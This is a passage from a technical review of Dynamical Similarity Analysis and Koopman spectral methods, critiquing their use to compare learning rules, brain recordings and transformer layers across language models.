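The comparison with 55% may overstate DSA's advantage, because each DSA dataset pooled several trajectories and so provided more evidence per decision. The classifier could also have used speed alone, if each rule had its own typical speed. In the example above, halving the learning rate changes the factors for gradient descent from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8, which gives a DSA distance of 0.36 even though the rule is the same.

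In the other test, the researchers trained small three-layer linear networks on a regression task, 50 with each of four learning rules: gradient descent, two forms of feedback alignment, and Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The two forms of feedback alignment clustered together, so the researchers merged them into one class. The classifier then reached 89% accuracy, or 80% averaged over settings. Always answering "feedback alignment" would give 50%, since half the networks were in that class.

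*Beyond Geometry* proposes using the same approach to find out how animals learn. Researchers would train networks on an animal's task with several learning rules and see which rule's networks cluster with recordings made while the animal learned. The shortage of data would be a serious obstacle. One measurement per day for 30 days, with four delays, gives only 26 transitions for fitting a matrix that has 2,025 entries at rank 45.

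### Equivalent training runs

Redman and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance between Koopman eigenvalues to compare training runs of fully connected networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. Eigenvalues suit this purpose because runs with the same dynamics have the same eigenvalues, even if they start from different random weights and take different paths. In the example of $3x^2 + 2y^2$, gradient descent has the eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.6 whether it starts at (1, 1) or at (−2, 3).

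This distance loses little information compared with DSA if the networks learn by plain gradient descent. Close to a minimum, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights by a symmetric matrix, and for symmetric matrices the two measures agree up to a scale factor. With momentum, the matrix is no longer symmetric, so the measures can differ by more than a scale factor.

But a single run may not reveal all the eigenvalues. If gradient descent starts at (1, 0), $y$ never changes and the factor of 0.6 does not appear. Different starting points can therefore give different spectra, so the evidence for equivalence is stronger when many runs of each kind give the same spectrum.

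### Tasks with shared components

In Guilhot and colleagues' experiment on compositional tasks, DSA ranked networks by how many subtasks they had practised, which suggests that it can detect shared components. In another comparison across tasks, a network's inputs and starting weights also mattered.

*Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues, 2024) compared five architectures on six tasks involving perception, memory, timing and context. For most pairs of tasks, a linear classifier could distinguish the networks' dynamics before any training, so the difference must have come from the inputs. An ordinary DSA fit does not separate the effect of inputs from a network's own dynamics.

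Training made some pairs of tasks easier to separate and others harder. Tasks with no components in common remained separable whatever the initial weights, but tasks that shared components were clearly separable only with some initial weights. A claim that two tasks produce different dynamics therefore needs the same comparison on the same networks before training as a control. Guilhot and colleagues' ranking is less exposed to this problem because all their groups learned the same compound task.

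The study of modular arithmetic also held the task fixed. If the networks that developed phase codes lie close together on its map of DSA distances, the distances reflect a difference that researchers can establish without DSA.

### How much solutions vary

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used DSA to measure how much networks trained on the same task differ in their solutions. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: flip-flop memory, sine wave generation, comparing two pulses across a delay, and tracking a position from velocity. In the main experiments, they trained 50 networks of 128 units on each version of a task, starting each network from different random weights. They measured the spread of the networks' dynamics by averaging the DSA distance over all 1,225 pairs of networks.

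For comparison, the researchers also measured the spread in the networks' weights and behaviour. They measured the spread in weights as the distance between connection matrices after the best reordering of neurons, and the spread in behaviour as the standard deviation of the networks' errors on trials longer than those in training.

| Change | Spread of dynamics | Spread of weights | Spread of behaviour |
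|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty for complex or dense connections | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal representations instead of relying on its random starting features. Larger networks normally show less feature learning, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rate so that it stayed constant as size increased. The spread of representations, measured with SVCCA, did not follow the same pattern as the spread of dynamics, measured with DSA, so DSA added information that the geometric measure lacked.

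The result for harder tasks supports the "contravariance principle", the idea that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. But part of this effect could come from the measurement, because the researchers made tasks harder by adding input channels or lengthening the delay, and both changes alter the inputs. In the earlier example of two one-variable networks with decay factors of 0.5 and 0.8, the fitted coefficients differ by 0.30 when the inputs are uncorrelated in time. If successive inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the coefficients are almost equal, at 0.97 and 0.99, although the networks have not changed. A longer delay could have a similar effect, because little happens during a larger share of each trial, which pushes every fitted matrix towards the identity.

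The evidence is firmer for another way of making the task harder, which required networks to report the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign. Their dynamics gained additional line attractors. The results for network size and feature learning are also more reliable, because the task inputs stayed the same. Repeating the analysis with InputDSA would show how much of the effect of task difficulty remains after accounting for the inputs.

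Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their behaviour on longer trials more varied. A low DSA distance on training trials therefore does not reliably show that networks will generalize in the same way. The fit covers only the states the networks visited during those trials, and they can reach other states on longer ones.

### Trained networks and motor cortex

Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, used DSA to compare networks with recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, with five sessions from each monkey. Each network had 100 units and controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Some networks first learned to reach between many points across the workspace. Others learned only the laboratory task of reaching from a central point to one of eight targets.

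Bu and colleagues divided the DSA distance by the sum of the two matrices' norms, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The pretrained networks averaged 0.045 and the task-only networks 0.076. Among the pretrained networks, the score worsened from 0.032 to 0.047 and then 0.052 as the number of practice points fell from 25 to 15 and then 8. In one passage, Bu and colleagues attribute this trend to denser recurrent connectivity, but they varied the density of the practice points instead.

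These scores need a reference point. Two steady oscillations that differ by 1 Hz, sampled every 10 milliseconds, would score 0.031, and one would complete one more cycle than the other over the one-second analysis window. To judge whether 0.032 is a close match, an analyst would need the distance between the two monkeys, or between two halves of one session, on the same scale.

The preprocessing also makes low scores easier to obtain. The researchers smoothed the spike counts with a Gaussian with a 50-millisecond standard deviation. Random noise smoothed this way has a correlation of 0.99 between samples 10 milliseconds apart, so a one-step fit to it is close to the identity matrix. The researchers also averaged the trials for each target, which removes the fluctuations that distinguished the matched decision circuits. CCA ranked the networks in the same order as DSA. Alex Williams, in The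 Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, recommends reporting several metrics for such comparisons, but agreement between metrics is weaker evidence when they all use the same smoothed averages.

The ranking reversed when the monkey and the networks had to reach for two targets in sequence, both shown in advance. Networks that learned this task from scratch scored 0.025 and 0.049, while the pretrained networks scored between 0.067 and 0.100. Bu and colleagues conclude that single and double reaches depend on different mechanisms. The pretrained networks may also have done worse because they had less freedom to adapt, since the researchers froze their recurrent weights and retrained only the module that supplied task inputs. However, pretrained networks with the same restriction matched the recordings better than networks trained from scratch on a task with a continuous series of random targets.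 Each comparison used one set of recordings, so neither shows how much the result would vary between animals.

*Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* compares networks trained to control a simulated primate arm by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, with networks trained by supervised learning, which uses examples of the correct output. Only the reinforcement-trained networks matched activity in the monkeys' motor cortex in both geometry and dynamics, and the match depended on the arm having realistic mechanics. Bu and colleagues trained all their networks by supervised learning, yet describe the best of them as nearly identical to the recordings. The two studies may have used different standards for a match, or broad practice may make up for the lack of rewards.

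One result from the reinforcement study does not depend on a similarity score. When something disturbed their movements, the monkeys and the reinforcement-trained networks adapted in very similar ways, but the supervised networks did not. This is a stronger test than a match on the original task, because a network that shares a circuit's mechanism should also respond to new conditions as the circuit does.

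### "Preserved dynamics" across animals

Some claims that animals share dynamics rest on geometric measures. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* defines latent dynamics as the activation over time of the dominant patterns in a neural population, which is a trajectory rather than an update rule. The researchers aligned these trajectories with CCA.

The trajectories matched well. Across 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys, the correlations after alignment were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from a single session, and far higher than those between randomly chosen stretches of behaviour. A decoder trained to predict hand movements from one monkey's aligned activity worked almost as well on another monkey's. The researchers also found preserved trajectories in the motor cortex and striatum of four mice, although the correlations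 were lower, probably because the mice's movements varied more.

If one invertible map aligns two trajectories at every moment, it also aligns each recorded step, so the alignment is evidence about the dynamics along the recorded path. But it does not show what either circuit would do if its activity left that path, or whether the circuit or its inputs produced the motion. The three matched decision circuits would align perfectly, because their average trajectories are identical.

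The trajectories also matched while monkeys planned a reach without moving, so feedback from the moving arm cannot account for all of the similarity, although input from other brain areas still could. The researchers trained pairs of recurrent networks to produce similar behaviour with different trajectories. CCA aligned these pairs less well, so similar behaviour does not guarantee a match.

*Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* compares the activity of premotor neurons when a monkey handles an object and when it watches someone else do so. Here too, the evidence comes from trajectories aligned with CCA. It shows that trials with four different objects are related to one another in a similar way in both conditions, which is a geometric finding, although the title describes the signals as "dynamically similar". By contrast, *Dynamical models reveal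 anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks* fits a dynamical model to each person's brain scans and compares the models' attractors, which were more alike within a person than between people.

### Recordings with a known answer

Very few tests of DSA on brain recordings have had a known answer. *Beyond Geometry* left experimental data to future work, and nobody knows the true update rule of a monkey's motor cortex. The rat decision recordings offer a partial check, because behaviour gives independent evidence of when the rats stop using new clicks.

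A simpler check is to record the same circuit twice through different neurons, which should give equivalent dynamics. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, ran a version of this test for another purpose. In recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex, they compared subsets of neurons with the full population. Some subsets covered the full range of response types, and others came from a few clusters of similar neurons. DSA, like most of the other measures, gave near-perfect similarity in almost every case.

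Bertram and colleagues count this as a weakness, because the score does not reflect how work is divided among the neurons in a population. It is closer to a success for a measure of dynamics, although it helped that all the neurons responded to the same stimuli. The test covers only pairs that should match, so researchers also need to test recordings known to differ.

Simulated recordings can supply both kinds of pair. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five tasks and generated artificial spikes from their activity. Researchers can fit a model to the spikes and use DSA to compare it with the network that produced them. This comparison requires the network's true activity, so it is not possible with a brain.

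The toolkit also shows that comparing models fitted to recordings, instead of the recordings themselves, is risky because the model with the best fit can have the wrong mechanism. In a simulated memory task based on the hippocampus, Versteeg and colleagues gave the fitted models more internal dimensions. The share of variance in firing rates that the models reproduced rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of the models' internal activity that the true activity could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The simulated network stored its memory in the timing of an oscillation, while the models' internal activity looked like that of a network that stored it in firing rates.

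## Transformers and large language models

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds an update to this vector. It computes the update from the vector itself and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors of earlier tokens.

A dynamical similarity measure needs a rule that takes one state to the next, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a step. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes three "clocks" that could play the part of time:

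| Steps | State | Same rule at every step? | What acts as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (depth) | Residual stream | No, each layer has its own weights | Attention to other tokens, if the state covers one token |
| Tokens (generation) | The whole text so far | Yes | Each new token |
| Training steps | The weights | Only if the learning rate and optimizer settings stay fixed | Each batch of data |

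### Which steps count as time

When depth is treated as time, the text stays fixed while the state passes through the layers. The update rule changes at every step, and there are few steps. Farid puts the number between 6 and about 100, so long-run concepts such as attractors need finite-time versions. Using delays also reduces the number of transitions available. A model with 36 layers gives 37 states for each token, and ten delays leave only 27 transitions.

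The changing rule also makes conjugacy too easy to satisfy. Let $f_\ell$ and $g_\ell$ be the maps of layer $\ell$ in two models of the same width and depth, and suppose that all of these maps are continuous and have continuous inverses. If the relabelling may differ from layer to layer, we can choose any $h_0$ and set

$$h_{\ell+1} = g_\ell \circ h_\ell \circ f_\ell^{-1}.$$

Then $h_{\ell+1} \circ f_\ell = g_\ell \circ h_\ell$ at every layer, so the two models count as equivalent whatever they compute. The comparison is informative only if the same relabelling has to work for all layers. Differences in depth also complicate the comparison, much as differences in sampling rate would. A direction that grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer in a 12-layer model grows as much overall as one that grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer in a 24-layer model.

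When each token is treated as a time step, the model applies the same weights at every step, which suits the standard methods better. But each new token is an input, and when the model generates text, that input depends on the model's state and on chance. Farid points out that the state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and never returns to an earlier value. Claims about loops in generation therefore apply only to the most recent tokens. The residual stream at the latest token is a partial observation of this state, because attention can retrieve information from any earlier token.

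Sampling temperature can also affect the comparison. At low temperatures, a model chooses its most likely token more often and tends to get stuck repeating itself. In Farid's experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models, larger models needed a higher temperature to escape the same kind of loop. A dynamical distance between two models of different sizes at the same temperature could therefore mostly reflect that one is repeating itself.

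The comparisons of learning rules and small training runs described earlier treat training as time. In a large model, the training dynamics are rarely autonomous, because the learning rate follows a schedule and the statistics of the data can change. Researchers more often compare the depth map at different stages of training. In Pythia models with 1, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) found that coupling between layers was low early in training and rose later, ending higher in the two larger models. Farid also studied Pythia and found that training made each layer stretch small perturbations more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretched became less aligned. These findings seem to conflict, perhaps only because the two measures of alignment capture different things.

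### Sequence models as delay embeddings

Researchers have analysed sequences of word vectors with dynamic mode decomposition since at least 2019. *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete, 2024) later gave a theoretical reason to expect dynamical structure across tokens. It proposes that a model that predicts the next value from past values may construct a delay embedding of the system that produced the sequence. Attention can retrieve earlier values, so even one layer can build a delay vector.

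One study trained one-layer transformers and state-space models on noisy, partly observed time series. State-space models replace attention with a recurrence that carries forward a summary of the past. Both types of model learned a usable embedding of the hidden system, but the state-space models predicted more accurately, needed fewer parameters, and reconstructed unobserved variables better before any training. One likely reason is that their units have different decay rates and so already store different weighted sums of past values, whereas untrained attention returns something close to a plain average.

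This account complicates comparisons between models, because if two models embed the same deterministic source, their activity is conjugate to the source and therefore to each other. A transformer and a state-space model could match perfectly because both had learned the dynamics of the data, even though they process it differently. Text is not deterministic, so the argument applies only loosely to language models, but some of the similarity between two models given the same text must come from the text.

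Persistence within one model can also come from the text. *The residual stream has a geometry of time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that information lasting across many tokens is concentrated in a few directions of the residual stream. Activity along a direction could persist because the model stores something there, or because the direction responds to a slowly changing feature of the text, such as its topic.

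A match across tokens also does not establish that two models share a recurrent mechanism. A feedforward network can reproduce the output of any recurrent network on sequences up to a fixed length if each layer applies the recurrent update rule for one time step and receives that step's input. A transformer is a feedforward network while it reads a text, because nothing flows from later layers back to earlier ones. A loop exists only when it reads its own output. As the feedforward chain discussed earlier shows, fitted "intrinsic dynamics" do not necessarily indicate recurrence.

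An analyst could include the tokens as inputs in the fit, as InputDSA does. But a language model is trained to predict the next token from its state, so state and input are correlated, and the correlation should be stronger in a model that predicts better. The fit may then separate the effects of state and input less reliably in a large model than in a small one. Giving both models the same random sequence of tokens would weaken the correlation, but it would test them on text unlike what they normally process.

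### Spectra from token to token

Zhang and colleagues used KoopSTD, their measure based on Koopman eigenvalues, to compare hidden states recorded from language models given a range of instructions. Recordings from larger models clustered more tightly than those from smaller models. In slides for a later project, *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues identify the recordings as last-layer states of GPT-2, so each time step must be a token. They call the finding a dynamical scaling law, under which larger models have more stable and coherent internal dynamics.

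The scaling law describes how much one model's dynamics vary between inputs, so it does not imply that two models, of the same size or different sizes, have similar dynamics. The difference in spread between model sizes could also have simpler causes. Farid's survey lists "massive activations", a few very large values in the residual stream that hardly depend on the input. If these dominate the recordings more in larger models, different texts will produce similar spectra, and KoopSTD's invariance to uniform rescaling would not prevent this. Estimation error may also differ between sizes. Repeating the comparison without the largest channels would test the first explanation, and adding a split-half baseline for each model would test the second.

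Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, use the spectrum to steer training instead of comparing models. They treat the last-layer state as a system driven by the randomness of token sampling,

$$x_t = \mathcal{F}(x_{t-1}, \omega_t),$$

and fit a Koopman matrix to the states along each generated answer. Their score, dynamic spectral dispersion, is the variance of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. During ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the score fell sharply within the first 50 steps, along with the variety of the model's word choices. Adding a term that favours high dispersion on successful answers prevented this collapse, and they report a relative performance gain of 10% for vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

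The dictionary of observables is learned from the initial model and then frozen, so that scores can be compared between stages of training. Even then, equal scores do not establish that two models have similar dynamics. A system with eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.5 has the same dispersion, 0.04, as one with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9, although activity lasts much longer in the second. A set of steady oscillations has zero dispersion however many frequencies it contains.

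### One linear map for all layers

Most Koopman studies of depth also describe one model at a time. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) fitted an operator to each layer of an untrained model to predict whether its training would diverge. A diverging run received a higher risk score than a stable one 99.5% of the time. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed all the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how the layer responds to small changes around one state. DMD instead averages over many states.

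Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, studied seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 exam questions on each of 57 subjects. For each model and subject, they pooled the transitions between layers over all questions and fitted a single matrix to them, a DMD operator of rank 100. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, the error in predicting the next layer's state averaged 18% of that state's length. The variance explained was about −0.04 for the first layer, 0.35 and 0.48 for the next two, about 0.99 from there to layer 33, and 0.73 for the last. They conclude that the map from one layer to the next is nearly linear except near the input and output.

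The residual connection alone could produce such numbers. Suppose that each layer adds an update with 10% of the length of the state, perpendicular to it and impossible to predict. A model that assumes nothing changes then has an error of

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.10,$$

and it explains 99% of the variance without capturing anything that the layer does. Kayal and Dashti did test this baseline, on five subjects. Assuming no change gave an average error of 0.245, compared with 0.190 for DMD, an improvement of 22%. For a single step, these errors correspond to 94.0% and 96.4% of the variance.

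If the ratio of DMD's error to the no-change error were the same at every layer, DMD would explain $1 - (0.190/0.245)^2 = 40\%$ of the squared size of the update. This is better than predicting no change, but far from near-linearity. Some of the 40% may also be trivial, such as a uniform change in the state's length. If every layer lengthened the state by 10%, multiplying by 1.1 would predict the next state perfectly, while the no-change baseline would have an error of 9%.

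An analyst could test whether the fit captures the layers' computation by swapping updates between questions, so that at each layer the state for one question receives the update the model computed for another. This preserves the residual connection, the size of the updates and the average growth, but breaks the link between each state and its own update. If DMD fits the real data no better than the swapped data, its success comes from those preserved properties. The analyst would need to test both fits on held-out questions.

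Random weights can also produce structured dynamics, so an untrained model with the same architecture is a second control. Farid measured how closely the residual streams of different tokens point in the same direction, from 0 when their directions cancel to 1 when they coincide. In GPT-2 with random weights, this value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 across the layers, while in the trained model it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. A pattern across depth may therefore come from the architecture, and training may even remove it.

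The residual connection affects DSA as well. Two fitted matrices close to the identity can be written as $I + E_1$ and $I + E_2$. Orthogonal alignment leaves $I$ unchanged, so it cancels from the Euclidean distance, which becomes $\|E_1 - CE_2C^\top\|_F$. It does not cancel from the angular distance. Take

$$E_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

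$E_1$ stretches one direction and shrinks the other, while $E_2$ rotates the state. The angle between them is 90 degrees under every alignment, but adding the identity to both reduces it to 8 degrees. For comparisons across layers, it is therefore better to subtract the identity before computing an angle.

Kayal and Dashti use the fitted operators to compare subjects. For each subject, they take the 50 strongest modes, the directions along which the operator moves the state, and measure the angles between the subspaces these modes span. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. When they split each subject's questions in half, the two halves matched each other 97% of the time, against 2% by chance. Econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their three nearest subjects,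 which Kayal and Dashti suggest could reflect a shared form of quantitative reasoning.

It is doubtful that these groupings depend on dynamics. Using 100 modes gave the same 72% as using 50, even though with all 100 the subspace no longer depends on the eigenvalues or on how the operator divides into modes. If the layers left every state unchanged, this subspace would be exactly the span of the 100 strongest patterns in the states. Where the states lie may therefore carry most of the information about the subject. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test a static baseline, such as the principal directions of the hidden states.

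They also did not test whether two models treat a subject the same way. The angles cannot be used to test this directly, because the axes of two residual streams do not correspond and their widths may differ. An analyst could instead compute the distances between all 57 subjects within each model and correlate them across the two models, as RSA does for responses to stimuli.

### Comparing models across depth

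Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, did compare different models. They follow the residual stream at one token position and treat what attention writes into it as an input $u_\ell$, so that

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + u_\ell + m_\ell(x_\ell + u_\ell),$$

where $m_\ell$ is the rest of the layer. They describe the state with a dictionary $\Psi$, usually of 32 observables, and fit $\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\Psi(x_\ell) + Bu_\ell$ with a version of DMD with control.

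Fitting a separate matrix to each layer gave a lower relative error on held-out data than fitting a single matrix to all layers. The error fell from 0.433 to 0.263 in GPT-2 small, from 0.417 to 0.326 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.291 to 0.244 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The eigenvalues of neighbouring layers typically differed 3 to 12 times as much as those from two halves of the data for one layer. A pooled operator like Kayal and Dashti's therefore describes an average of the layers, which does not match any actual layer in the model.

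Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvalues of $A$ can be recovered from data, with an error that shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples. The main conditions are:

- The dictionary is closed, whatever the input.
- The inputs vary in every direction.
- The inputs are uncorrelated with the state.

Identifying individual modes also requires the eigenvalues to be well separated.

Real models meet these conditions only partly. The dictionary was not closed, since its one-step error was between 15% and 30%. In every model, some combination of the inputs had a correlation of at least 0.82 with the state, because attention computes its output from the same residual stream. Removing the predictable part of the input before the fit shifted the eigenvalues by 5 to 9 times the split-half difference. Analysts who treat attention differently will therefore get different spectra from the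 same model.

The error shrank at the predicted rate in Qwen3-8B-Base (fitted exponent −0.506). In GPT-2 small the exponent was −0.286, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much data instead of the predicted four. The modes were less reproducible than the eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen selected the 16 modes that contributed most to a language task in GPT-2 small, and selections from independent samples had a median agreement of 0.29. Removing the eight most important modes reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 25%, while removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%.

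They also check whether the eigenvalues describe real changes across depth. The residual stream gets longer from layer to layer, and when they added the logarithm of its length to the dictionary, the largest growing eigenvalue came within 3% of the measured growth factor in all three models. In theory, however, that observable should have an eigenvalue of 1, because multiplying the length by a factor $g$ only adds the constant $\ln g$ to its logarithm. The length itself would have the eigenvalue $g$. The match may come from other observables that grow with the state.

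To compare models, Dhor and Chen counted two spectra as different if their distance exceeded the split-half distance within each model. They included three copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting weights, which a useful test should not separate. The test found differences in all 36 comparisons between model families, but also in all 9 comparisons between copies, where the smallest distance was 4.6 times the split-half distance. Because the test also separated the copies, the 36 differences between families do not show that it is useful.

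The split-half distance was too low a baseline because both halves use the same dictionary, while different models have different ones, and an imperfect dictionary introduces a bias that more data do not remove. Dhor and Chen therefore recommend judging distances between models against distances between retrained copies of the same model. By that standard, the spectra do carry information. At the middle layer, the median Wasserstein distance was 3.9 times the split-half distance between copies and 9.2 times between models from different families. A pair from different families was further apart than a pair of copies 97% of the time. The families also differ in size, training text and tokenizer, so the result does not show which of these differences the spectra reflect.
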